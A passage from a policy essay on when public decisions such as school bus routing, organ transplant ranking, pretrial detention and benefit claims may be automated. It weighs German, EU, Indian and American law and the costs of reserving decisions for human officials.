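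Disputed values get the least attention, and Germany's Administrative Procedure Act comes closest to testing for them. Since 2017 it has let an authority fully automate a decision only if a law permits this and the decision leaves no room for discretion or assessment. For example, an authority can automate a fee set by a fixed table, but not a judgement about whether someone's hardship deserves an exemption.

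The legal rules mostly concern decisions about particular people, and barely address who should choose the formula that a machine applies to everybody. Suppose a European transplant service ranked patients with the American points formula for lungs. A patient who was passed over might be able to use Article 22, but that article doesn't cover who should set the formula's weights. Article 14 might not apply, because the AI Act generally doesn't cover programs that only carry out rules people have written.

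### Buses, lungs and jail cells

Here is how the tests come out for three decisions:

| | Routing a school bus | Ranking transplant candidates | Detaining someone before trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from a mistake | Usually a longer ride | Possibly death | Lost liberty, perhaps a lost job, or a crime that detention would have prevented |
| Can anyone undo it? | Yes, within days | No, once someone else has the organ | A judge can order release, but can't give back the time |
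| Rights at stake | Few, except for pupils with a legal right to transport | Equal treatment | Liberty and the presumption of innocence |
| Disputed values | Few | Many, in the weights and rating scales | How many needless detentions one prevented crime is worth |
| Chance to appeal | A phone call may be enough | Usually too late for a particular organ | Yes, if a court hears the appeal quickly |

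A machine can plan bus routes without a person approving each one, as long as parents can reach someone with the power to change a route. School start times involve far more disputed values, so Boston's timetable program needed different treatment from its routing program, even though the same team built both.

Transplants are less straightforward because a mistake can kill and nobody can reverse it. That is a good reason for people to choose the ranking formula carefully and watch its results, but a poor reason to have them rank each patient. In the early 1960s, a committee of Seattle residents chose which patients with kidney failure would get dialysis. *They Decide Who Lives, Who Dies*, Shana Alexander's 1962 article in Life magazine, describes how members considered patients' income, marriages and churchgoing. A published formula at least treats two patients with the same medical facts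 alike, and it causes no delay while a donated lung deteriorates. Patients also need a way to correct errors in their records before an organ becomes available, because an appeal afterwards can't get it back.

Every test suggests that a judge should decide on detention before trial, but that leaves open what the judge may look at. India's draft would keep all risk scores away from judges. The EU AI Act would allow some scores, which it classes as high-risk systems, but it bans predicting crime from a person's profile alone. The Wisconsin study gives India's proposed ban some support, since the score did not clearly improve the judge's decisions and would have been harsher than the judge if used alone.

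But a judge without a risk score still has to predict whether the defendant will come back to court. India's draft ban would also cover any future tool, including one that could free more people without more crime. Courts could never find out whether a tool did this, because the draft forbids them to use test results in real cases. An exception for supervised trials of these tools would keep most of the protection and let courts find out.

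### Putting value choices to elected bodies

When a decision depends on disputed values, requiring one official to approve it gives that official a choice that belongs to the public. AI could instead set out the major value choices and leave them to democratic bodies. Caputo's proposal would do part of this by using AI to reveal the assumptions behind American agencies' decisions. Under it, agencies would keep a dossier on each AI system used in official action, recording its purpose, tests and versions, and judges would defer to agencies that had properly audited their systems.

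An AI that revealed such assumptions could have shown the American organ board in 2025 how much its new distance scale would matter, so that the board could vote on the scale with that knowledge.

American law already sends some value choices to elected politicians. Under the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, Congress must clearly authorise policies of great public importance. But most value choices inside software are smaller. Caputo cites an inventory in which federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact". Congress could not realistically debate the weights in 445 systems, but it could set limits for the agencies and ask to see only the choices that go beyond them.

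It is also unclear which elected politicians should choose. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (June 2026), the Supreme Court ended Congress's long-standing power to protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. An agency that refers a value choice to "the elected government" may now be referring it to the president alone.

### The cost of reserving too much

India's courts had more than 56 million pending cases when the draft appeared (rawveg, 2026, *Fifty-Seven Million Cases*). The National Crime Records Bureau found that about three quarters of India's prisoners in 2022 were awaiting trial. For them, a slow human decision can do as much damage as a wrong one, so it makes sense that the draft encourages courts to use AI for translation, transcription and paperwork.

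Reserving decisions for people also preserves human inconsistency. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag found that Colombian applicants in one Miami court had a 5% chance of asylum with one judge and an 88% chance with another. Differences between the cases might explain a little of that gap, but surely not most of it. A machine could help without deciding these cases, by showing each judge how colleagues had ruled on similar ones.

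Human decisions can also be biased, as Seattle's dialysis patients found, and adding a machine doesn't necessarily remove the bias. The EDPS quotes legal scholars who warn that mixed systems can produce "the worst of both worlds", in which people slow the machine down and make it less consistent, while the machine makes it harder for them to consider each case properly.

An office can limit these drawbacks by reserving only part of a decision for people. Suppose a benefits office receives 3,000 claims a day. Its 20 caseworkers each work seven and a half hours a day and need 20 minutes to review a claim properly, so together they can review 450. If the law requires a person to decide every claim, either the backlog grows by 2,550 claims a day or caseworkers spend only three minutes on each claim.

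Now suppose the machine may grant a claim by itself but only a person may refuse one. If the machine would refuse one claim in ten, the caseworkers have 300 claims to review and enough time left to check 150 of those it granted. Some people will get money they aren't entitled to. Elected politicians would have to decide how much of that to accept so that nobody is refused a benefit unless a person has read the claim.
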